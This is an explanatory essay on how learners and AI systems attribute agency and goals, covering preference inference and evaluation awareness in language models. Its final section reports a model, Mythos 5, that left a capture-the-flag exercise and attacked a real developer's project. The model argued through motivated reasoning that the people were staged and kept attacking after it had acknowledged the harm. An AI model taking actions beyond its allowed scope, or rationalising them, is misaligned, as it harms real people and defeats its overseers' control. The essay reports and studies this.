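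Success on such tests would not show that a learner can tell agents from devices, because every episode contains an agent. A test in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) has the same limitation. It compared a vision model that was given the concept of having a goal with one that had to infer it, but used only animate actors. A model that attributed goals to everything that moved could do well on such a test. To detect this error, the test would also need to include objects that move without having goals, such as windblown pots.

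### Reporting agents more readily

A designer who worries more about misses than false alarms can lower the learner's threshold for reporting an agent without changing its beliefs. After two laps of the small square, the neutral learner assigns a probability of about 6% to an agent, so it would report one with a threshold of 5% but not with a threshold of 10%.

Although the learner's own probability stays accurate, the bias can spread if someone uses its reports to train another learner. If the first learner reports an agent in a hundred cases like this one, only about six of those reports will be right. A second learner that treats all hundred as confirmed sightings will wrongly learn that things that move in circles are agents.

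### Learning from text about people

Language models could also pick up an agent bias that nobody designed. People write mostly about people, and often explain events by what someone wanted. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) suggests that models trained on such text may copy the way people attribute behaviour to a person's character or to the situation, and reports biases in three open models.

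The clearest evidence about intentions concerns the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave models 80 short stories and had them rate from 0 to 10 how intentionally the character had caused the side effect. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring.

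| | Harmful side effects | Helpful side effects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Llama, pretrained | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Mistral, pretrained | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| Gemma, pretrained | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 9.9 | 6.1 |

The pretrained models had learned only to continue text, and they distinguished little between harmful and helpful side effects. After fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, all three models rated both kinds of side effect as more intentional than people did. However, the human figures come from only 22 participants who read 20 of the stories, and a larger fine-tuned Gemma rated helpful side effects at 3.8, below the human average.

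If this bias comes from text about people, pretraining on that text was not enough to make it visible. Raimondi and colleagues think the tendency was latent in the pretrained models and fine-tuning amplified it. The pretrained models may instead not have been able to do the task well enough to give meaningful ratings. Replacing the fine-tuned model's activity at a single layer with the pretrained model's almost eliminated the difference between harm and help, which at least shows that the effect depends on something fine-tuning changed.

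Bill is an agent either way, so these ratings can identify false intentions but not false agents. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) has the same limitation. It had language models record what the speakers in a dialogue believed. The models rarely recorded a false belief, but they added beliefs that nothing in the dialogue supported, most often in the longest dialogues.

Non-human things make a better test. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) found that older models tended to rate a behaviour the same whether a person or a robot performed it, while human participants rated the two differently. GPT-4 did better on intentions, where the differences between its ratings for people and robots correlated moderately (0.64) with the differences in participants' ratings.

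Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, asked three small models how far things such as robots, oceans and cheetahs have minds. On average, the models attributed less mind than 500 people did to technology, nature, animals and chatbots. The researchers then suppressed the internal signal that leads the models to refuse harmful requests. Scores on the 0-to-10 scale rose by about 2 points for technology, nature and chatbots, which put them above the human averages. They rose by 1.6 points for animals but stayed below the human average. (The paper's discussion contradicts its results on one point, stating that the models over-attributed mind to technology even before this change.)

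Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses the attribution of minds to anything that isn't human. If so, a model can learn from text to attribute minds to many things and then learn not to mention them. But removing the safety-training signal might also make a model more likely to agree with whatever a question suggests, which would raise its mind-attribution scores without showing what it believes.

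In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to Heider and Simmel's film. They showed nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, twelve animations of two triangles, in which one coaxes or mocks the other, one chases or follows the other, or both drift at random. The models saw each animation as a single image of 16 numbered frames and described what was happening. Other language models then rated, from 0 to 5, how much intention each description attributed to the triangles.

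The models attributed too little intention to the coaxing and mocking triangles, averaging 2.3, while adults in an earlier study averaged 4.3. The highest-scoring model reached 3.1. The models also attributed little intention to triangles drifting at random, averaging 0.9.

That doesn't show that the models are cautious about agents, because they may have failed to see the movement. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the frames for four of the models without telling them, the scores hardly changed. When those models saw only one frame, their average score for the random animations rose from 1.0 to 1.5, while their average for the coaxing and mocking ones fell from 2.7 to 2.0. With less evidence, the models distinguished less between the two kinds of animation and attributed more intention to the triangles in the random ones. The single-frame test used only four random animations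 and ran once per model, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

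## Goals inferred where there are none

A learner that considers only agent explanations will infer a goal for anything it watches, even a plastic pot rolling in the wind. It avoids this error when it watches a person, who does have goals, but it still faces the underlying problem that many different goals fit the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the difficulty is serious. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores how much the person wants each thing, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, which is what the person would do in every situation, and must infer p and R from it.

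Suppose that Ana always takes tea from a vending machine and never coffee. At least three combinations of planner and reward fit:

| Planner | Reward | What an AI serving Ana would bring |
|---|---|---|
| Picks whatever scores highest | Tea +1, coffee −1 | Tea |
| Picks whatever scores lowest | Tea −1, coffee +1 | Coffee |
| Presses the tea button regardless | None | Nothing in particular |

The last row is a device explanation. Any other reward would fit too if paired with a planner that ignores it and presses the tea button. More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows Ana's whole policy and can predict her perfectly.

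### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several hypotheses fit the data, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They argue in two steps that this rule fails here.

The first step shows that some empty explanations are nearly as short as any explanation can be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shortest program that reproduces everything Ana does is a million bits long, and that an instruction to apply a planner to a reward takes 100 bits. Any planner and reward that fit Ana will reproduce her behaviour when combined with that instruction. The planner and reward must therefore take up at least 999,900 bits together, or the combination would be shorter than the shortest program.

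But another short instruction can turn the program for Ana's behaviour into a planner and a reward. One such pair is a planner that follows Ana's policy, with a reward of zero for everything. Another is a planner that chooses whatever gives the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what Ana would do and 0 for doing anything else. If each of these instructions is also 100 bits long, each pair takes up at most 1,000,100 bits, and the true pair can be at most 200 bits shorter.

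The second step is the claim that the true pair is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A correct planner would have to specify how strong this bias is for chocolate and for wine, and how both vary from person to person. People also disagree about which choices are biased, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. Picking one account of Ana's biases therefore adds information that her behaviour doesn't contain.

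Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this step is only a conjecture, and there is a good reply to it. Ana's behaviour comes from a complicated brain, so any program that reproduces it will be long, but the one built from her real desires and biases might still be the shortest. Their argument would also count against physics. One could always replace the laws of nature with a single "law" that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the real laws. A small advantage in length is also enough. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior, a true pair that is 20 bits shorter than a rival starts out about a million times as probable.

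It is hard to know whether the true pair has that advantage. A brain may not divide neatly into one part for wants and another for planning, so the shortest program for Ana's behaviour might use a different division.

The reply does not rule out the reversed pair, in which Ana wants coffee and always fails to get it. "Pick the highest score" and "pick the lowest score" are equally long instructions, and flipping the sign of every score adds almost no length. In physics, the choice between two equally short theories that make the same predictions rarely matters, but here it matters a great deal because an AI that serves Ana acts on her reward, and under one of the two rewards it would bring her coffee for the rest of her life. So simplicity alone is not enough to identify her reward, even if the conjecture is wrong.

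A learner can rule out the reversed pair by assuming that people usually choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what a person values or what counts as a mistake, and observation alone can't supply them. Orseau and colleagues' learner avoided the problem in a similar way, by assuming that an agent wants one of four balloons. But ruling out one bad pair leaves others close to it, such as one whose planner follows Ana's policy blindly except when she buys shoes, so a learner may need many such assumptions.

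People seem to have these assumptions already. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, a follow-up post, argues that people can judge one another's motives because they all use much the same theory of mind, and get similar results when they apply it to themselves. If so, the assumptions that help people understand a neighbour would also lead them to see motives in a storm, since nothing in the assumptions indicates when they don't apply.

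Looking inside the system doesn't remove the need for assumptions either. *Learning human preferences* describes a case in which we have an agent's entire algorithm but no labels for its parts. Calling one module "beliefs" and another "preferences", or swapping those labels, wouldn't change how the program runs. The post suggests adding assumptions until only one labelling fits, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. These would help with a person. But a thermostat's setting also changes more slowly than its temperature reading, so the first assumption would label the setting a preference. That assumption can identify which part would be the goal if the system had one, but it can't show that the system has one.

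### What a tidy room reveals

A learner can also infer preferences without watching anyone act. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that a household robot arrives in a place that people have already arranged to suit themselves. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in a busy room, someone has probably been taking care not to knock it over. The robot should therefore avoid the vase, even if nobody mentions it.

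Their algorithm asks how probable the present room would be under different preferences:

P(room | preferences) = Σ P(past | preferences)

The sum covers every sequence of past events that would have led to the room's current state. The algorithm then searches for the preferences that make that state most probable.

Suppose Alice has walked through the room 20 times, with a 10% chance of breaking the vase each time if she doesn't care about it and a 1% chance if she does. The vase then has a 12% chance of surviving if she doesn't care and an 82% chance if she does, so it is nearly seven times as likely to be intact if she cares. If the vase stood in a corner where she never walks, it would survive either way, and finding it intact would not be evidence of whether she cares.

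Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms. In one, two apples were in a basket that had started empty. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more without instruction. In another, a vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The algorithm found no evidence that she cared about the vase and broke it. It spared the vase when the researchers withheld Alice's starting position, because its inference then included routes on which she could have broken it.

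The algorithm also inferred some preferences that Alice didn't have. The routes to her door usually crossed carpets, so it inferred that she slightly liked standing on carpet. In a room with a toy train, a battery was missing and the train was running, so it inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. Those two preferences explain the missing battery almost equally well. Neither mistake did any harm in these tests, but a robot that acted on the second might throw out all the batteries in the house.

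The algorithm avoided worse mistakes because it had a model of how its small world worked. In that model the toy train moved along its track by itself, so the algorithm didn't infer that Alice wanted the train in any particular place. A simpler rule that penalised all change did much worse. It broke the train immediately to keep it in place.

Real robots lack such complete knowledge, and Shah and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell whether people created a feature of the scene. Suppose a robot finds dead leaves in a neat line along a garden fence. It starts with a 1% probability that the owner wants leaves there. It expects to find such a line 90% of the time if the owner wants one, and 1% of the time if the owner doesn't care. The line is then 90 times as probable if the owner wants it, so the robot's probability rises to 48%, and it may start carrying stray leaves to the fence.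 If the robot also knew that wind produces such lines in 80% of gardens whose owners don't care, the probability would barely move from 1%.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives a similar example of reading a scene.

This 2020 paper describes a hypothetical robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. The paper argues that if the carpet is pristine, people must have avoided walking on it, so the robot should too. That is a sensible guess, but the carpet would also be pristine if someone had laid it that morning.

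The method can also miss real preferences. As Shah and colleagues point out, people want the air to contain oxygen, but the algorithm wouldn't infer this because nobody arranged for it to be there.

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extended the idea to simulated robots, using learned models to work backwards from the present. Their algorithm could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of it being performed. But each snapshot came from a robot that was performing a skill, so the result can't show what the algorithm would infer from a robot that had fallen over.

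### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Even when there is a person to learn from, the learner needs a model of how people's wants lead to their actions, and every such model is wrong to some degree. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which of these errors a learner can tolerate.

A model that assumes people always act optimally leaves no room for mistakes. The noisy-rationality model assumes only that people choose better actions more often. With it, a learner can still identify the best course of action despite people's mistakes, as long as they choose the best action more often than any other. To rank all the possible courses of action correctly, the learner can be wrong only about how noisy the person is.

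Neither model tolerates a wrong discount rate, which is how much less a reward is worth for each step one has to wait for it, or a wrong account of how actions change the world. In 2022, Skalse and Abate thought that a small error of this kind would "presumably" lead to a reward similar to the true one. Two years later they showed that this isn't guaranteed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all courses of action identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. However small the error in the discount rate, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one. (They call rewards at this distance "nearly orthogonal", or almost unrelated, though by their formula unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart.)

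In an invented example, a learner assumes that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.91. It infers that a person gets 910 points for stepping up to a fence and loses 1,000 for stepping away on the next move. The later loss is worth 910 now, so the two cancel and the fence has no effect on what the person does. The learner therefore can't tell from behaviour whether these points are real. But if the true discount is 0.90, the later loss is worth only 900, and each brief visit to the fence gains 10 points. An AI that used this reward with the correct discount would pursue a goal that nobody has, going to the fence again and again.

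These are worst cases. A learner biased toward simple rewards would be unlikely to infer the points at the fence. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the rewards a learner can infer may avoid some of the problem, as long as the true reward is among them.

They also show that, for a wide class of models including noisy rationality, a tiny error in the observed behaviour can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Someone who slightly prefers tea might choose it 51 times in 100, while someone who slightly prefers coffee might choose tea 49 times. These two people behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Likewise, a learner that sees a coin land heads 51 times in 100 might infer that the coin slightly prefers heads. An AI that tried to satisfy this preference would turn the coin heads up every time, because even a slight preference makes one option the best.

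*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. A person who is slightly mistaken about a task may behave in a way that is explained by a reward close to the true one. If so, the inferred reward works about as well in new settings as the person's own behaviour allows, apart from the usual error from limited data. This makes small human mistakes less worrying, but it doesn't protect against mistaking an object for an agent, because an object such as a coin has no true reward for the inferred one to be close to.

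### Where one agent ends and another begins

So far, the learner has been given movements already grouped by system. With raw data, it has to infer the grouping as well. In December 2025, a contributor to an online AI alignment forum described a method for doing this that starts from a table of numbers recorded over time, with no labels showing which columns belong to which agent.

The method first discards the variables that hardly change. It then groups the rest by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable helps to predict another. Finally, it tests whether each group has a statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, made up of inputs (what the group senses) and outputs (what it does). Given the present state of the boundary and the interior, the next state of the interior and the next state of the outside world should be independent:

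P(inside next, outside next | now) = P(inside next | now) × P(outside next | now)

Real boundaries are imperfect, so the method allows a small amount of remaining dependence. If the groups fail the test, it repeats the process with fewer groups.

In simulations with simple artificial agents, the method quickly merged agents that interacted or shared resources, because each one's state helped predict the other's. It also counted separate solar panels as a single agent, because they all responded to the sun in the same way. The method's creator came to think this made sense, and for prediction it does, since you can tell what all the panels are doing by looking at one.

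Both results would be a problem for an AI that serves people. It might treat two flatmates who cook, shop and argue about the heating together as one agent with an odd habit of turning the radiator up and then down again. It might then settle on a temperature that neither flatmate likes. It might also mistake a hundred people who take the same train every morning for one agent because their movements are identical.

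The solar panels passed the test, although their output follows a fixed rule, which makes them devices by the definition used here. A boundary shows that something is fairly separate from its surroundings, not that it has goals. The method's creator proposes to infer the goals afterwards by inverse reinforcement learning, but this will assign a goal to a solar panel too.

Markets are harder to classify. One could call a grain market an agent because it repeatedly produces the same result by different means. When a harvest fails in one region, prices rise and grain flows there. If a flood closes the road, the grain arrives by rail. This looks like the unity that Bennett required, in which one goal connects acts that otherwise have little in common.

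The case against treating the market as an agent is that the traders' own goals already explain the market's behavior, and that the market as a whole may have no stable preferences. If money passes from people who buy bread to people who buy beer, more grain will go to breweries even though no individual's tastes have changed. It would be very strange for a person's preferences to reverse whenever they moved coins from one pocket to the other. Treating the market as an agent may still be a useful shortcut for predicting the price of grain. But an AI that served both the market and the traders would count the traders' wishes twice, and would give most weight to the wishes of the rich.

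In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, and only indicates how well a particular model fits a system. They criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts its behaviour well. Their examples involve a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. If there is cheese, the mouse might want that piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. With two mice, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

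Not all the examples support such a strong conclusion. When there is no cheese, MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the mouse a score of zero, which reasonably records that its behaviour provides no evidence. An experimenter can also learn more about what the mouse wants by, for example, swapping the cheese for a different kind or feeding the mouse first. And as Dennett argued about the stockbroker, how well a goal predicts the mouse's behaviour does not depend on the observer.

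The problem of how finely to specify a goal is more persistent, because experiments always leave some distinctions untested. This matters more for helping than for predicting. Someone can predict that a mouse will run to the cheese without knowing whether it wants cheese or just food, but someone who wants to help the mouse and has no cheese needs to know whether it would also accept bread.

### Serving everything that might be an agent

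An AI that serves every agent it finds will have less to give the people it was built for. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from 2022, faces a version of this problem. It would have an AI search its own model of the world for agents, work out the goals of one of them, the human operator, and pursue those. It measures an agent's intelligence by how rarely a random policy would do as well at the agent's goal:

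intelligence = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well)

On this measure, a thermostat can easily outscore a person. If it has made 40 correct choices between "on" and "off", a random policy would match it about once in a trillion tries, which gives it a score of 40. A person who picks the best of four dishes on ten evenings scores only 20. The proposal acknowledges that its "Agentometer" might rank chess programs, evolution and thermometers above people, and that it would need a very reliable way to recognise the operator. It also mentions a related plan that would exclude most thermometers by limiting the search to agents who helped to bring the AI into existence.

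Suppose instead that an AI has no such way of recognising people and tries to be fair to everything. It looks after a building with 10 people and 10,000 objects. It is certain that the people have preferences and gives each object a 1% chance of having them. If it weights each one's supposed wishes by that probability, the people count for 10 and the objects for 10,000 × 0.01, or 100. The people's share is

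10 / (10 + 100) ≈ 9%

The AI would infer the objects' wishes from their behaviour, which is mostly staying where they are. Since those wishes would carry 91% of the weight, the AI would have a strong reason to stop people from moving the furniture.

If the 1% were accurate for each object separately, about 100 of the objects would have preferences, and a small share for the people might be fair. The harm comes from an inflated probability. If the evidence supported a chance of only 1 in 100,000 for each object, the objects would count for 0.1 in total and the people would keep 99% of the weight. An agent bias that multiplies the odds by 1,024, as in the earlier example, would raise 1 in 100,000 to about 1%. This bias would hardly matter for a single chair, but here the AI applies it to 10,000 things at once, and anyone who wanted more influence could add objects built to look like agents.

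The result also depends on what the AI is unsure about. Its 1% might be the probability that all 10,000 objects have preferences, with a 99% chance that none do. The calculation above would still give the people 9%. But the AI could work out the people's fair share in each case and take the average, weighted by probability. The people would get everything if no objects have preferences and about 0.1% if all of them do, for an average of 99%. Both methods use the same probabilities, so accurate probabilities alone don't determine how much weight the people get.

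A simple way to protect people is to ignore anything that is less than 50% likely to have preferences. In the building, this would give the people all the weight. But if the 1% estimate were accurate for each object, the rule would also exclude about 100 objects that do have preferences.

A strict test may also exclude whole kinds of mind. The assumptions that help people understand one another, such as the one about red faces and shouting, are of little use with an octopus, and may work badly even with some people, such as someone who can't move or speak. An AI that requires a single body with a clear boundary may overlook a mind spread across many machines, and one that requires efficient pursuit of a goal may overlook a young child. But loosening all these requirements until nothing could be missed would lead the AI to infer goals where there are none again, as in the building full of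 chairs.

Part of the conflict comes from using one test for both agency and experience. Goals predict a chess program's moves very well, but that doesn't show that losing makes it worse off. Someone who can't move may be in pain while doing almost nothing that reveals a goal. An AI that gave others weight only according to how well goals predict their behaviour would help the chess program win and leave the person unattended.

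## Language models that suspect a hidden tester

Language models sometimes wrongly conclude that an ordinary request, a news story or even the date is part of a test that somebody has staged for them. A robot makes a similar mistake when it thinks the owner arranged a line of windblown leaves.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025, and the model refused to believe it was 2025. It accused Karpathy of tricking it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologised.

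Internet access did not always solve the problem. In February 2026, a user who read Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on everyday questions found that it often treated true search results as fiction. When the user asked who led the US Department of War, the model suspected that news from 2026 was satire or came from an alternate reality. On another question, it reasoned that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone seemed to be testing how it handled information about the future. It still answered reasonably nearly every time.

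Gemini 3's underlying mistake was about time rather than agents, because it treated the end of its training data as the present. People use a model for months or years after its training data end, so a later date is to be expected in ordinary use. A sailor who returns from a year at sea and reads an unfamiliar prime minister's name in the newspaper should suppose that the old one has left office, not that someone has printed a fake newspaper to fool him.

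A model that overlooks the passage of time needs some other explanation for an unexpected date. It may suspect that someone is tricking it, but there are other possibilities. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, an older model attributed the same mismatch to a faulty clock on the user's computer. This explanation was also wrong, but it blamed a device instead of accusing someone of lying.

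### How often models take real use for a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to judge that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five two-choice questions, such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark or from live use. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

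The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real transcript, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models.

Like d′, AUROC measures sensitivity and ignores response bias, so it does not show how often a model raises a false alarm. If a model answered "test" to four of the five questions for every test and to three of the five for every real conversation, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, yet a majority vote would label every real conversation a test. Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly because it ignores response bias, since a question that mentions evaluation may itself push a model towards answering "test".

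In a separate experiment, six models judged whether real coding sessions were tests. They answered "test" 50% of the time when the session involved a model from the judge's own family and 52% of the time when it didn't. The judges had to pick one of two labels, so random guessing would produce about the same rate, and the answers don't distinguish conviction from a guess. The judges also had no information about how common tests are, so the result doesn't show how often models in ordinary use think they are in a test.

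The answers also depended heavily on the question. For two sets of realistic tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never chose "test" when asked about the motive behind the request, but chose it roughly 90% of the time or more when asked where the request came from. Both answers can be reasonable, because a tester can reuse a task that somebody once needed done.

Some of what made the real sessions look staged came from the AI rather than the user. Li and colleagues cut sessions down to the user's first message and the AI's first reply. Sessions with GPT-5.4 then scored 72% on average, but the average fell to 41% when each judge wrote its own reply to the same messages. Evidently the style of GPT-5.4's replies made the exchange look like a test, although a reply's style is poor evidence of who sent the message or why.

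*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reported a much lower false-alarm rate in ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.2 classified its own past conversations, each in a fresh session. It labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from every kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The false alarms seemed to come largely from people who were informally trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments. Some of these are barely errors, because someone who sets a chatbot a riddle to see how it copes is testing it, and homework is a test of the student.

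Models mention being tested far less often when nobody asks about it. Williams and colleagues examined the reasoning that GPT-5.2 produced during real conversations and found explicit thoughts about being in an alignment test in 0.018% of cases. Reasoning about oversight more generally, which they call metagaming, appeared in 0.12%. The true figures could be higher, because a model may suspect a test without writing the thought down.

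### Telling a model that it is deployed

Models can suspect a test even when they are told that they are talking to real users. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told models this in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The models still answered that they were in an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time. They were more suspicious of text that read as though an AI researcher had written it, with technical vocabulary and citations, than of plainer text. Versions trained to reason at length were also more suspicious than the ordinary versions, by 9 to 31 percentage points. They noticed details such as an "unusually structured specification", which the ordinary versions dismissed as something a real user might write.

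The models were right to answer "evaluation", since Baek and colleagues were testing them and the system prompt was untrue. A model has good reason to discount such a statement if testers often make it. Suppose that testers include it in 20% of tests and real operators include it in 5% of deployments. The statement is then four times as likely in a test, so a well-calibrated model should become more suspicious on reading it. The models in this study did not go that far, and were less suspicious with the statement than when told that someone was monitoring them. But a model that has learned to discount such reassurance will also discount it when it is true.

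### Real people as staged personas

A much more harmful case occurred in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a prepared network to find a hidden piece of data. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and tried to attack an unrelated software developer's project. It referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though the exercise's designers had invented them.

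Some suspicion was reasonable. UK AISI explains that it runs these exercises on simulated networks, so much of what Mythos 5 encountered was artificial. But a simulated network is weak evidence that a stranger on a public website is also part of the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model judged that the year was probably 2026 and that GitHub, where the developer shared code, was "genuinely real". It still took the developers for part of the exercise.

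In November, AISI researchers published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They asked the model whether the developer was real and catalogued 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. The table shows some of them, with the share of Mythos 5's answers that included each.

| Argument that the developer was staged | Share of answers | Why it fails |
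|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file for AI coding tools | 90% | Human developers who use these tools have such files |
| The developer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Many real developers mention them |
| The exercise must have a solution | 34% | This assumes that attacking the developer is the solution |
| The project fits the exercise's theme | 21% | Mythos 5 found it by searching for that theme |
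| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |
| Independent sources agree about the dates | 1% | Agreement is evidence against staging |

In the most common argument, Mythos 5 cited a file named CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, as a sign that the designers had planted the project as bait. But if, for example, 55% of planted projects and 50% of projects by real developers who use AI tools have such a file, the likelihood ratio is 1.1. If the model started with a 1% probability that the project was planted, the file should raise it to 1.1%. Ten independent clues of the same strength would together raise it from 1% to only about 2.6%.

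The clues are also not independent. A developer who uses an AI coding assistant is likely both to mention it in a profile and to keep a file of instructions for it, so the file adds very little evidence once the model has read the profile.

The file looks like strong evidence of a planted project only if the model compares that explanation with the wrong alternative. If the alternative is a real developer who never uses AI tools, and 1% of such developers have the file, the likelihood ratio becomes 55 and the probability that the project was planted rises from 1% to 36%. The same error made a grey patch look like a face when "plain surface" was missing from the list of options.

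The argument about agreeing dates was rare, but it is the most worrying in the table because a model that uses it takes evidence that the internet is real as evidence of deception. Suppose a staged internet would show an inconsistency in half of all checks, and the real one in none. Each clean check then halves the odds of staging, so ten divide them by 1,024. A model that takes inconsistencies as signs of staging, and their absence as a sign of very good staging, can never discover that it is wrong.

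One of Anthropic's internal models reached a similar conclusion in a separate incident. According to Anthropic, the model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. This is a simulation hypothesis, which attributes a learner's observations to an agent running a simulation. Such hypotheses can also arise in formal models of learning. Checks that find nothing wrong aren't evidence for or against a flawless replica, because the real internet would give the same results. The replica hypothesis should also start with a very low probability, because hardly any tester could build such a replica. The model eventually realised its mistake and stopped its attack, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident.

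### Why the mistakes point the same way

Every argument that Järviniemi and colleagues judged invalid supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Random carelessness should have produced some bad arguments for the opposite conclusion too. The pattern is less striking than it sounds, because the researchers drew their list from answers that often argued for "simulated", and people are less likely to notice a bad argument for a true conclusion. Still, something seems to have biased the model toward concluding that the developer was simulated.

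This suspicion might come from an agent bias. That explanation fits Gemini 3, which inferred from an unexpected date that someone was tricking it, but it fits Mythos 5 less well. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 attacked real systems during an exercise that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the rest of the record. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the evidence came from a real system, although a general bias towards seeing hidden designers should have affected them too. But the comparison is imperfect because the original model's instructions had stated that it had no internet access, and the fresh copies didn't see those instructions.

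The suspicion might instead be a sensible lesson from training. Developers train models on huge numbers of constructed tasks with automatic graders, so a model that assumed a grader was present would nearly always be right during training. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that signs of evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The habit produces false alarms only when the model carries it into ordinary use without adjusting for how much rarer tests are there. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that 0.76% of one model's internal deployment traffic contained signs that the model thought it was in a simulation.

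Training could explain why Gemini 3 thought of tests and why Mythos 5 began with a suspicion, but it is a weaker explanation for what Mythos 5 did when the evidence changed. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the model's summary of its own progress and let the model continue from there, while another program simulated the responses so that nobody was harmed. They made up to 16 edits, each of which made it clearer that the developer was a real outsider or weakened a supposed link to the exercise.

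After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when the researchers asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it kept attacking, and did so in all 25 runs with the full set of edits. In another 25 runs, the summary also included a section saying that the developers were real and that the model must not attack them, and Mythos 5 still attacked in three of those runs. Its answers changed with the evidence much more than its actions did. If an honest belief that the developer was staged had driven the attack, changing that belief should have stopped it.

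As an attack went on, Mythos 5 also became more likely to answer that the developer was simulated. The researchers had another model, Opus 5, assess whether anything Mythos 5 had seen during the attack justified this change. Opus 5 judged that the new evidence pointed against a link between the developer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and towards a link in only one run.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the model seems to favour whichever conclusion would make it acceptable to finish the task. They add that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability is probably not the cause. Anthropic reached a similar view of its own incidents. In July it reported that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, but in September it withdrew this explanation, which it said relied too much on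 the model's statements about itself.

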